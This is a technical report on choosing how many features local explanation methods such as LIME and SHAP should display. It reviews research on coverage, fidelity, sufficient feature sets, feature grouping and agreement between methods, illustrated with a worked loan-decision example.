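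A second run may not pick the same features. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction about a breast-cancer case 100 times, using 1,000 altered copies and K = 5 each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. The other two places went to different features in different runs, so a doctor who ran the software twice could have received two different explanations of the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to the random copies and to the lasso, which tends to select irrelevant features early on.

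S-LIME checks each selection with a statistical test. If the two leading candidates are too close to separate, it generates more copies and starts again. At a 5% significance level, a result of p = 0.20 from 1,000 copies would call for about 3,800. The method needs a cap on the number of copies because two equally important features might never separate. It adapts the number of copies but still takes K as an input. A developer could instead show only the features that survive repeated runs, which would have left three in the breast-cancer case. The Variables Stability Index, which *OptiLIME* (2020) uses, could help by scoring from 0 to 1 how consistently repeated runs select the same features. But a feature can be unstable because it is nearly tied with another important one, and leaving out both would make the explanation stable but less adequate.

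Correlated features can also make the lasso's choice arbitrary. If debt ratio and missed payments rise and fall together, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the sample can reverse the choice. Standard LIME largely avoids this problem with tabular data because it alters each feature independently, although *LIME* warns that doing so can create unrealistic copies. The R package iml samples from the original data instead, which makes the copies more realistic but preserves the correlations, so the choice may still be arbitrary.

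Fit is also a limited guide to K because it doesn't depend on who the reader is. The lime library reports a measure of fit, R², with each explanation, and a developer could raise K until R² reached 0.9, but the resulting K would be the same for an auditor with an afternoon to spend and an applicant reading a letter. Koriche and colleagues do consider the reader, but their algorithm cannot measure what the reader can handle. They justify a small k by citing Miller and later research on interacting variables, neither of which sets a maximum for a chart that people can read one bar at a time.

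## How much of a prediction a few features account for

A designer choosing K would want to know how much of a prediction three, five or ten features usually account for. Several studies have measured this, but their results vary, partly because the models differ and partly because "account for" can mean several things.

### Signed and absolute coverage

The table below adds up the loan applicant's eight attributions one at a time, from the largest to the smallest.

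| K | Feature added | Running total | Share of +0.50 | Total ignoring signs | Share of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio, +0.22 | 0.22 | 44% | 0.22 | 29% |
| 2 | Missed payments, +0.18 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.40 | 53% |
| 3 | Short credit history, +0.10 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 66% |
| 4 | Income, −0.08 | 0.42 | 84% | 0.58 | 76% |
| 5 | Recent applications, +0.06 | 0.48 | 96% | 0.64 | 84% |
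| 6 | Savings, −0.05 | 0.43 | 86% | 0.69 | 91% |
| 7 | Account age, +0.04 | 0.47 | 94% | 0.73 | 96% |
| 8 | Employment length, +0.03 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.76 | 100% |

Signed coverage is the sum of the shown features' contributions divided by the total of +0.50. Absolute coverage ignores minus signs, dividing the sum of the contributions' sizes by the absolute total of 0.76. With three features, signed coverage is 100% but absolute coverage is 66%.

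Signed coverage can fall as an explanation becomes more complete. Adding income to the three-feature chart lowers it from 100% to 84%, even though the loan officer can now see how income affected the prediction. Because of that drop, a designer who relied on signed coverage alone would show only the first three features.

Absolute coverage never falls when K rises, but it can be misleading when a model has many features. Suppose the lender's model had another 400 features, half with an attribution of +0.001 and half with −0.001. They would cancel out, leaving the prediction at 0.80, but would add 0.40 to the absolute total. The top three features' share would drop from 66% to 43%, although none of the extra features matters.

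### Four features from LIME and SHAP

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a Python toolkit that scores LIME and SHAP explanations. They use "conciseness" for what this report calls K, and they measure something close to signed coverage, which they call local concordance:

local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and g(x) is the prediction that the K features add up to. For the loan applicant, three features give 0.80, which matches the model's prediction and scores a perfect 1. Four give 0.72, which is 0.08 away, so the score is 0.92. Even an uninformative chart can score well above 0, because one with no features would give the average estimate of 0.30 and score 0.50.

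Amparore and colleagues point out that SHAP attributions are certain to add up to the prediction only if the explanation shows all of them. They demonstrated the problem on a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that uses ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone often consumes caffeine. For one person, the forest gave a probability of 0.72. They explained this prediction 50 times with each method, showing four features each time (K = 4).

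| Average score at K = 4 | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |

SHAP's four largest attributions brought the total to 0.67, so the six missing features would have changed it by a net 0.05. LIME's surrogate was 0.22 away from the prediction on average. But SHAP did much worse on local fidelity, which measures how often the explanation and the model agree about altered copies of the case. Amparore and colleagues warn that this test favours LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to similar copies. The two methods also chose different features, and LIME's four were better for predicting what the model would do with similar people, while SHAP's four reproduced this prediction more closely.

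Amparore and colleagues then tried three values of K on six kinds of model, with 100 people from the same dataset. SHAP's concordance rose with K for every model. LIME's stayed low for three models, including a neural network, even at the highest K. Local fidelity hardly changed with K. A higher K helps if the explanation has left out important features, but not if a linear surrogate fits the model poorly even with all ten features.

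A short explanation can point to the wrong decision. Amparore and colleagues found cases in which the K features were not enough to reproduce the model's classification. Suppose the lender refuses applicants whose estimate is 0.55 or more. A chart that shows only debt ratio adds up to 0.52, which would mean approval.

LEAF also tests whether an explanation works as advice. It changes the features shown until the explanation predicts a different decision, then runs the model on the result. In one example, a neural network put a 49-year-old smoker's heart risk at 0.81. Changing three features, including systolic blood pressure (from 235 to 125.5), lowered the estimate to about 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.50. Amparore and colleagues chose this example because the advice worked. On the caffeine data, explanations of neural networks gave poor advice at every K they tried, while those of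 linear and logistic models were much more reliable.

These results date from 2021, and both software packages have changed since. The models were also small. The neural network in the main comparison had one hidden layer, and the random forests had 50 trees.

### Three, five and seven features

The most systematic figures on what extra features add come from a global explanation. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on seven datasets and used SHAP to rank the features by their average absolute attribution. They then fitted a linear model to the forest's outputs using only the top three, five or seven features. They measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the forest's outputs that the linear model reproduces, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

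| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output (4 features in all) | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Air quality | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| California house prices | 0.738 | 0.808 | 0.828 |
| Airfoil noise (5 features in all) | 0.556 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Concrete strength | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.627 |
| Bike rentals | 0.427 | 0.430 | 0.456 |

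In the five datasets with at least seven features, going from three to five features raised fidelity by about 0.05 on average, and going from five to seven raised it by about 0.01. This gives some support to stopping at around five. But fidelity varies much more between datasets than between values of k. Three features reproduce nearly all of the power plant model's behaviour, while seven reproduce less than half of the bike rental model's.

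A low figure doesn't always call for a longer list. On the airfoil dataset, the linear model with k = 5 already uses every feature, yet it misses 37% of the variation, which must come from curves and interactions that no linear model can express. The figure also depends on the type of model being explained. For bike rentals, five features gave a fidelity of 0.436 when Kim and colleagues explained a gradient-boosted ensemble and 0.590 when they explained a support vector machine trained on the same data.

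The extra features can also be harder to interpret. In the bike rental data, each of the top three features had a clear positive or negative effect. The share of features with no clear direction rose to 26% with five features and 30% with seven. In the California data, however, that share fell from 22% with three features to 9% with seven.

None of these figures applies directly to local explanations. A local surrogate has an easier task in one respect, because a curved model is often closer to linear near a single case. However, a global ranking can leave out a feature, such as a past bankruptcy, that rarely matters but is decisive for one person. The best k for a whole model may therefore be too small to explain some people's predictions.

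### Five words or five phrases

*LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) is a variant of LIME for models that decide whether two records, such as product listings from two shops, describe the same thing. It explains each record separately and selects five features per explanation by default, so a user who looks at both explanations sees up to ten features.

Barlaug tested whether a user could reverse the model's decision by changing the features an explanation shows. A simulated user changes the feature with the largest predicted effect, then the next largest, until the match score, according to the explanation, has crossed the 0.5 threshold by at least 0.1. The model then scores the altered records. An explanation can fail because the predicted effects of its features are too small in total to cross the threshold, or because they are large enough but the model's decision stays the same. A combined score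 from 0 to 1 reflects both kinds of failure.

The tests covered 13 datasets and two models, a random forest and a small language model called BERT-Mini. LEMON starts with single words as features. If five words can't account for the decision, it tries stretches of two words, then four, and so on. The table gives average scores for pairs that the model classified as a match.

| Model | Five single words | Five stretches of adjustable length |
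|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| BERT-Mini | 0.76 | 0.94 |

K is five in both columns, so the improvement comes entirely from letting each feature cover more text. Many of these records repeat the same information in several places. When a song's title, artist and album all agree, for example, removing a few words has little effect. For company descriptions of up to 256 words, BERT-Mini's score rose only from 0.15 to 0.37.

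Methods with no limit on K didn't always do better. SHAP had no limit, yet it scored 0.71 on BERT-Mini's matches, compared with 0.76 for ordinary LIME with five features per record. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that extra features lowered the score. Landmark, which also had no limit, beat LEMON on three datasets when the random forest had found no match. Barlaug attributes this mainly to the lack of a limit, and adds that having no limit makes the explanations more complex and less specific.

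When a model decides that two records don't match, the reason is often something a record lacks, so deleting words from them changes very little. LEMON therefore also estimates what would happen if a word from one record appeared in the other. For the random forest, this raised the average score on non-matches from 0.20 to 0.73, again with K at five. Similarly, if the real obstacle to a loan was the lack of a guarantor, an explanation that could show only what was in the file might be inadequate at any K.

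Barlaug also tested the attributions' accuracy by changing one to three features at random and comparing the actual change in score with the predicted change. LEMON's average error was 35% to 51% of the predicted change, depending on the model and whether the records matched. Most of the other methods did worse. Coverage figures assume that feature effects add up, so they are less precise than they look.

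### When one feature seems to be enough

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, appear to show that one feature is often enough. They compared six local methods on random forests trained on four datasets with 11 to 35 features each, and counted how many features each method needed to reach 90% accuracy. LIME, three versions of SHAP and a method for decision trees called Tree Interpreter needed only one feature on every dataset. The sixth method, a local surrogate, needed one feature for credit risk, three each for income and cervical cancer, and six for heart disease.

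But in the same tables, the five methods that needed only one feature to reach 90% have an accuracy of just 7% to 45% with five features. Signed coverage can fall as features are added, but a fall from 90% to 7% is implausible. The percentages may be distances from the model's output, for which lower is better, since a similar column in the results for artificial data is headed "distance". That would also explain why the local surrogate supposedly reached 100% accuracy on heart disease with five features but needed six to reach 90%. Because the labels are so doubtful, the figures are weak evidence for one-feature explanations.

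The artificial data give another reason for caution, since a feature can evidently account for most of an explanation's total without being enough to determine the answer. In some of these datasets, the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds and no otherwise. The answer can't be worked out from one condition, so Ayad and colleagues treat the two features as equally important. Yet five of the six methods needed only one feature on average for a 90% approximation.

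### Features that guarantee the decision

A sufficient set avoids this problem because its definition refers to the model's decision, not to a sum of attributions. Let x be the applicant's record and c(x) the model's decision about it. A set of features S is sufficient if, for every possible record z,

zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S ⟹ c(z) = c(x)

Any applicant with the same values for the features in S would get the same decision. S is minimal if removing any one of those features would make this false.

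VoTE-XAI, the logic-based tool in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, finds minimal sets of features for ensembles of decision trees with a procedure called a deletion filter. It starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the decision, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Each feature needs only one test, because if a set without debt ratio, for example, fails to guarantee the decision, every subset of it will fail too.

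To follow the procedure by hand, suppose the loan model adds up the effects of its features and the lender refuses anyone with an estimate of 0.55 or more. The second column of the table uses invented figures to show how far the estimate would fall if a feature took its most favourable value. The filter tests the features from the smallest attribution to the largest, and the third column gives the lowest possible estimate if the feature being tested and those already removed can all vary.

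| Feature tested | Largest possible fall | Lowest possible estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment length | 0.04 | 0.76 | Remove |
| Account age | 0.05 | 0.71 | Remove |
| Savings | 0.01 | 0.70 | Remove |
| Recent applications | 0.08 | 0.62 | Remove |
| Income | 0.01 | 0.61 | Remove |
| Short credit history | 0.13 | 0.48 | Keep |
| Missed payments | 0.21 | 0.40 | Keep |
| Debt ratio | 0.23 | 0.38 | Keep |

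The resulting set contains debt ratio, missed payments and short credit history. No improvement in the other five features could have gotten this application approved.

Testing the features in the opposite order gives a different set. The filter tests debt ratio first and removes it, because the estimate can't fall below 0.57 while the other features stay fixed. It can also remove income and savings, which brings the lowest possible estimate to exactly 0.55. It has to keep the other five features: missed payments, short credit history, recent applications, account age and employment length. This set is also minimal, meaning that no feature in it is redundant, even though it has two more features than the other set and leaves out the one with the largest attribution.

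With an additive model, the check at each step is a subtraction. In a real ensemble, the effect of one feature depends on others, and the combinations are too numerous to try individually. VoTE-XAI instead uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that computes the range of possible outputs for a region of inputs at once.

### Why these sets can be long

A minimal set needs more features when the decision is borderline, because a small improvement in almost any feature could reverse it. If the lender refused only applicants at 0.75 or above, the filter in the table could remove just employment length and savings, leaving a set of six features. The attributions and the estimate of 0.80 would not change.

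The guarantee also covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. A set may have to include employment length just to rule out a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If a model spreads its reliance over dozens of weak features, the set may have to include all but a few of them.

In the 5G study, which explained 268 correct alerts, minimal sets had fewer features than SHAP explanations. On one dataset, they had 6 to 15 features, compared with 20 to 25 for SHAP, but on the largest dataset they had as many as 41.

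The comparison makes SHAP explanations look longer than they would be in practice. The researchers counted every positive attribution, however small, to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. A chart that left out the negligible ones might have been as short as the minimal set, but it would have had no guarantee.

It also might not have contained the same features. In one type of network scan, the total number of bytes transferred appeared in about 92% of the minimal sets but had an average SHAP value of about zero. Both methods can be right, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of features, while a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. A feature that hardly matters on average can still be necessary to rule out an exception. All of SHAP's top-ranked features did appear in minimal sets, so the top of a SHAP list was a reasonable place to start in these datasets, though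 not always enough to settle the decision.

A single alert could have hundreds of minimal sets, so there is also a choice of which to show. VoTE-XAI found one in about two thousandths of a second, faster than SHAP. Listing them all took up to nine seconds per alert with 92 features, and about 17 hours on average for one type of attack with 478 features. An applicant shown only the five-feature set from the loan example would not learn that debt ratio had anything to do with the refusal, even though the explanation was provably correct.

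### Accepting a small error

A probabilistic sufficient set is shorter because it allows some exceptions. The condition becomes

P(c(z) = c(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the share of exceptions that the designer will tolerate. The two-condition loan explanation of Koriche and colleagues is a set of this kind, with δ = 0.02.

In the additive loan model, debt ratio and missed payments alone don't guarantee a refusal, because the estimate would be 0.48 if the other six features all took their best values. But an applicant would need good values for nearly all six to bring the estimate below 0.55. If only 3% of applicants with the same debt ratio and missed payments had such values, the two features would form a sufficient set with δ = 0.03. The applicant would read two reasons instead of three, and 97% of applicants who shared those two features would be refused.

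The percentage of exceptions depends on which applicants the designer counts. Among people with long credit histories, it might be more than 3%. The designer must also decide how to vary the other features. Varying them independently creates some unrealistic applicants, while using real records may leave few people who match on every feature in the set.

Allowing exceptions also makes the search harder. Adding a feature to a strict sufficient set can never weaken the guarantee, but adding one to a probabilistic set can lower the percentage. This applicant's income is better than average, so adding it to the set would leave cases that are closer to approval, and a larger share of them would be exceptions. A single pass of the deletion filter may therefore fail to find a minimal set, because it may keep two features when removing either one would break the limit but removing both would not.

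### Simulated readers and real ones

These measures of coverage, fidelity and sufficiency are all calculated without a reader. They can show that an explanation with three features leaves out a third of the absolute attribution, but not whether a loan officer would notice what is missing or make better use of eight features.

Barlaug's work gives some idea of how far apart the two can be, because people attempted the same task as the simulated users. Barlaug recruited 100 people with no background in computer science, showed half of them LIME explanations and the other half LEMON explanations, and asked them for the smallest change to the records that would reverse BERT-Mini's decision. When the model had found a match, 54% of the changes reversed the decision with LIME and 63% with LEMON. When it had found no match, 15% did with LIME and 49% with LEMON.

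The simulated users' average score of 0.94 on matches with LEMON means that at least 89% of their attempted changes worked. The simulated users followed the attributions exactly, whereas people had to interpret a chart and decide what to change. Barlaug suspects that the task was hard for lay people. Both groups saw explanations with the same number of features, K, so the experiment can't show whether a different number would have helped.

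## Grouped features and the comparison of methods

Two explanations that each show five features can cover very different amounts of the input, because one may show five columns of a loan file and the other five groups of twenty columns. Grouping can make a short explanation cover more of a prediction, but the features shown by two methods with the same K may then not be comparable.

### The loan example with five features

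Four of the loan applicant's eight features describe past borrowing: missed payments, short credit history, recent applications and account age. Their attributions are +0.18, +0.10, +0.06 and +0.04. A designer could show them as a single feature called "credit record", with a total attribution of +0.38.

| Feature | Attribution | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Credit record | +0.38 | 50% |
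| Debt ratio | +0.22 | 29% |
| Income | −0.08 | 11% |
| Savings | −0.05 | 7% |
| Employment length | +0.03 | 4% |

The top two features now account for 79% of the absolute attribution instead of 53%. The model and the applicant are the same, and K is still two, but the chart now covers five columns of the file instead of two.

Coverage can also rise because grouping has removed information. Suppose the designer merges debt ratio, income and savings into "finances", with an attribution of 0.22 − 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.09. Positive and negative attributions cancel inside the group, so the sum of absolute attributions falls from 0.76 to 0.50, and the top two features hold 94% of it. The chart looks almost complete, but the loan officer can no longer see that debt was a serious problem or that income helped. Grouping only features with the same sign avoids this cancellation for one applicant, but the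 signs may differ for the next.

### Common groupings

Explanations of images almost always need grouping. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) gives the example of a typical 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, so an exact SHAP explanation would require 2^50,176 runs of the model. A single pixel also means nothing to a person. Explanation software therefore divides the image into patches, or superpixels, which may be equal squares or irregular regions.

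Categories also need grouping, because many models can't process them directly and software splits them into columns. Occupation, for example, becomes one column per occupation, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. If each column counts as a feature, three places in a list of five might go to "teacher: yes", "nurse: no" and "driver: no". *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) suggests treating such columns as one group, since users care about the original category.

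Correlated features tend to share their joint contribution, which leaves each with a small Shapley value. Suppose the lender recorded debt ratio in six slightly different ways. Its attribution of +0.22 might split into six of about +0.04. A chart of the top five features would then show missed payments, credit history, income, recent applications and savings, and would omit debt ratio, the largest influence on the decision.

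When debt and income interact in a model, an ordinary list splits the interaction's effect between the two features. An explanation can instead give the interaction its own entry, which is closer to how the model works but requires the reader to consider both features together. Whether that entry counts as one feature or two is a matter of convention.

Jullum and colleagues propose grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help.

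### Shapley values for groups

The attributions of a group's members don't always add up to the attribution calculated for the group as a unit. Suppose three features produce a payoff of 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. If they are added in random order, the last one raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

If two of the three features are merged so that they always enter together, there are only two arrivals, and each is last half the time. The pair gets 1/2, down from the 2/3 its members had between them. Grouping them also raises the remaining feature's value from 1/3 to 1/2. For example, if a lender's model had a rule worth 0.30 that applied only to applicants with high debt, missed payments and a short credit history, grouping the last two as "credit record" would raise debt ratio's share of it from 0.10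 to 0.15.

The method of Jullum and colleagues applies the standard Shapley formula to groups instead of single features:

φ(Gᵢ) = Σ [t! (g − t − 1)! / g!] · [v(T ∪ Gᵢ) − v(T)]

Here g is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every set T of groups that excludes Gᵢ. T contains t groups, and v(T) is the model's expected output when only the features in T are known. With 50 features in five groups, the sum has about 35 trillion times fewer terms than the formula for single features.

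Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. The three-feature example breaks the first condition because the payoff depends on features both inside and outside the pair.

They also simulated models with ten features in three or five groups. With linear models, the gap between group values and sums grew as the features became more correlated. Adding products of two features from different groups made little difference, as expected, since two features share an interaction in the same way whether or not each belongs to a group. With non-linear models, however, interactions across groups produced a large gap even when the features were independent. This is puzzling because those interactions also involved only two features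 at a time. Estimation error may be partly responsible.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer sums, which take longer to compute and generally aren't proper Shapley values for the groups. But sums let a user who wants to know what makes up "credit record" see four attributions that add up to exactly +0.38, and regrouping other features doesn't change that total.

### How finely to divide an image

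Sevillano-García and colleagues tested how the number of patches affects LIME. They divided images from four standard datasets into square grids and generated five explanations of each image. With more patches, the surrogate matched the classifier more closely on the original image and on the altered copies. Part of this improvement is automatic, because hiding a smaller patch changes the image less, so the copies are more like the original.

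Finer patches gave a better match close to the image, but two other scores got worse. Repeated explanations of the same image differed more from each other, and the surrogate became less accurate about the effect of removing enough important patches to change the classification.

Square patches can also cut through objects. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, instead derived regions from the internal activity of a model that captions images and answers questions about them. When the model was asked what someone was doing and answered "drinking", one of the 11 regions captured the glass, whereas a grid of 12 square patches split it between several.

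The researchers concluded that 8 to 12 of these semantic features was a good number, because a few regions already held the main content and the computation stayed manageable. Eleven features have 2,048 combinations, few enough to evaluate them all with SHAP. A grid of 16 by 16 patches has 2^256 combinations, and an explanation based on only 2,048 of them can be unreliable. The researchers based the range of 8 to 12 on computing limits and their own judgement of the results, not on a test of how many regions people can use.

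The regions also don't always correspond to things a person would name. In one example, three of the ten extracted regions matched a face, a glass and a shirt, while several others followed edges and corners. Cafagna and colleagues found little sign that larger regions receive larger attributions simply because they cover more of the image. When they adjusted the attributions for region size in 100 explanations, the rankings stayed almost the same.

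### When two explanations agree

For Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the starting point was interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 24 said that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable. They compared the top features instead, typically the first five to ten. Krishna and colleagues turned this practice into several measures, including:

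feature agreement = number of features in both top-K lists / K

rank agreement = number of features in the same position in both top-K lists / K

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and stricter versions also require the signs to match. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanations a goal of training the model, uses the same definitions.

To see how the scores depend on K and on grouping, suppose a second method, B, explains the loan decision. Its figures are invented, and both columns add up to +0.50.

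| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.22 | +0.20 |
| Missed payments | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Short credit history | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Income | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Recent applications | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| Savings | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Account age | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Employment length | +0.03 | +0.03 |

With K = 3, method A's list is debt ratio, missed payments and short credit history, while method B's is debt ratio, recent applications and account age. Only debt ratio appears on both lists, so feature agreement is 1/3. The next table gives the scores for other values of K.

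| K | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Someone could say that these explanations strongly agree or strongly disagree, depending on the K they choose. Grouping has an even larger effect. After grouping, "Credit record" is worth +0.38 under method A and +0.40 under method B, the two methods rank all five features in the same order, and both measures equal 1 at every K. The methods give the credit record similar importance but still differ on which part of it mattered, and the grouped scores don't show this difference.

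Some agreement is also due to chance. If two methods each picked K of n features at random, their average feature agreement would be K/n. With K = 3, that is 0.38 for eight features and 0.60 for five, so grouping raises the score even when the choices are unrelated to the model. In one comparison, Krishna and colleagues used K = 5 on a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two lists of five must share at least three of the seven features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

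Rank agreement is harder to inflate, and in the experiments on this dataset it fell as K rose. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news texts, with K = 11, most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1.

Their results for images showed much higher agreement between methods that scored segments than between methods that scored individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored segments, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that use the model's gradients to score pixels had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Because the methods differed as well as the units, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping.

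*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* tests grouping more directly by comparing the same methods on words and on short phrases. One gradient method usually picked the noun in phrases such as "the ships", while another picked "the" about half the time. Choosing different words in the same phrase counts as disagreement when words are compared, but as agreement when phrases are compared. Grouping raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 complete overlap.

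The corresponding chance levels, 0.54 and 0.57, may make the improvement from grouping look larger than it is, because they assumed four selected words per sentence and the selection rule often picked more. Chance levels for the rule itself, which the paper obtained by shuffling each method's scores, were 0.56 to 0.60 for words and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases, so most of the apparent improvement may be chance. The paper warns that in other tasks it can matter a great deal which word in a phrase a method picks. If a model reads "not guilty", for example, an explanation that treats the phrase as one feature can't show whether the model took account of "not".

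In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) added up word scores to score each sentence of a news article. Explanation methods disagreed less when they split articles into segments and explained each segment separately. But a segment has fewer sentences than an article, so top-K lists will overlap more by chance here too.

### Matching groups before checking accuracy

Two methods can agree and both be wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) checks accuracy using models that are sums of separate effects, so the true contribution of each effect is known. One effect may involve several features, but LIME and SHAP give each feature its own number, so the paper's MatchEffects algorithm finds the smallest groups that can be compared fairly.

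It links an effect in the model to an entry in the explanation whenever they share a feature. Effects and entries connected by these links, directly or indirectly, form a group. It then compares the model's total for each group with the explanation's total.

Suppose one effect in a loan model combines debt ratio and income and contributes +0.14, and another uses only missed payments and contributes +0.18. An explanation gives +0.22 for debt ratio, −0.08 for income and +0.18 for missed payments. MatchEffects groups debt ratio with income, and their total of +0.14 exactly matches the effect's contribution. Missed payments form their own group, which also matches. An explanation that gave +0.04 to debt ratio and +0.10 to income would score just as well, because the model has no separate contributions for those two features.

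An explanation could score well by putting every feature in one group, since a single total is easy to get right. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also score the quality of the match. For each link, they divide the number of features that the effect and the entry share by the number that appear in either. They average these figures within each group and then across groups. In the example, the debt and income group scores 1/2 and missed payments score 1, for an average of 0.75. If the model combined all eight loan features in one effect, a list of single features would score only 1/8. Readers could tell from this low score that a correct total is little evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

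Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used the method to test five explainers on 2,000 artificial models. All five became less accurate as the models gained features and interactions, but SHAP was the most accurate. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the models, so its average on models with many features looks better than it should. The table gives the errors of LIME and SHAP on real data, measured as the cosine distance between the true and explained contributions. This distance is zero when the two sets of contributions are in the same proportions.

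| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Criminal defendants | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Criminal defendants | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home loans | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home loans | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

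SHAP's tiny errors are close to what the theorem of Jullum and colleagues would predict. The models are sums of separate effects, and KernelSHAP, the version tested, treats features as independent, so its attributions should add up to the right total for each group. The test confirms that they do, but it doesn't show whether SHAP divides a group's total usefully among its members. The test is also of little use for ordinary neural networks, which may combine every feature in a single effect and so leave only one group to compare.

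### Measuring the size of an explanation

K is the simplest measure of an explanation's size, but there are many others. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and found no agreed standard. The accompanying online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several ways to measure the size of a set of attributions. One is to count the features above a threshold. Another is to divide that count by the total number of features. A third uses entropy, which needs no threshold:

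H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is a feature's share of the absolute attribution. Entropy is easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy.

Sevillano-García and colleagues propose a conciseness score. For a model with one output, it is

conciseness = Σ (1 − |φᵢ| / |φ|max) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of features and |φ|max is the largest absolute attribution. The score is 1 if only one feature has any weight and 0 if all have equal weight.

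The table shows these measures for the loan example, first with eight features and then with the four credit features grouped. The last column adds the 400 tiny features (+0.001 or −0.001 each) from the earlier coverage example to the original eight.

| Measure | Eight features | Credit record grouped | 400 tiny features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with any attribution | 8 | 5 | 408 |
| Features at 0.05 or more, ignoring signs | 6 | 4 | 6 |
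| Share of features at 0.05 or more | 75% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Equally important features (e^H) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 51 |
| Conciseness | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Grouping shortens the explanation by most of these measures, but it raises the share of features above the threshold because it reduces the total number of features. The measures differ more on the tiny features. The explanation becomes about eight times as long when measured by entropy, while its conciseness score becomes almost perfect. A chart that left out attributions below 0.05 would not change.

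The count above a threshold is closest to what a user sees, but a fixed threshold can mislead when inputs vary in length. Kamp and colleagues point out that attributions tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so the same threshold may select fewer words. The catalogue addresses this by calculating the count over a range of thresholds. None of these measures shows whether a reader will treat a group as one chunk or mentally separate it into its parts.

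A fair comparison between methods has to use the same features as well as the same K. If one method scores pixels and another scores patches, a researcher can add up the pixel scores within each patch before ranking the patches. Both methods should also explain the same output, such as a probability, against the same comparison group, and the researcher should treat negative attributions the same way for both. It helps to report the chance level alongside agreement scores.

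Researchers disagree more about whether to fix K. Amparore and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same K to compare them. Sevillano-García and colleagues object that this stops a method from showing that one decision depended on more features than another. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how many features a method needs, but a designer with room for five bars wants to know which method does best with five. Reporting results for a range of K values would answer both questions.

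### What a group can hide

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that groups may give too little detail or conceal an important feature, but think the benefits far outweigh this risk when there are many features. They demonstrate their method on a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features, which they divide into personal information, track record and car information. Three bars, one for each group, are enough to show how the explanations for two drivers differ. For a single mother of four who commutes 27 miles, personal information raises the predicted risk the most. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims and a red sports car, personal information lowers the risk and track record raises it.

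They call the first result unsurprising because the mother has a long commute and two children who drive. But the personal information group has 13 features, including income, education and gender, and the chart can't show which of them raised her risk. An auditor couldn't tell from it whether the model had penalised her for being a woman.

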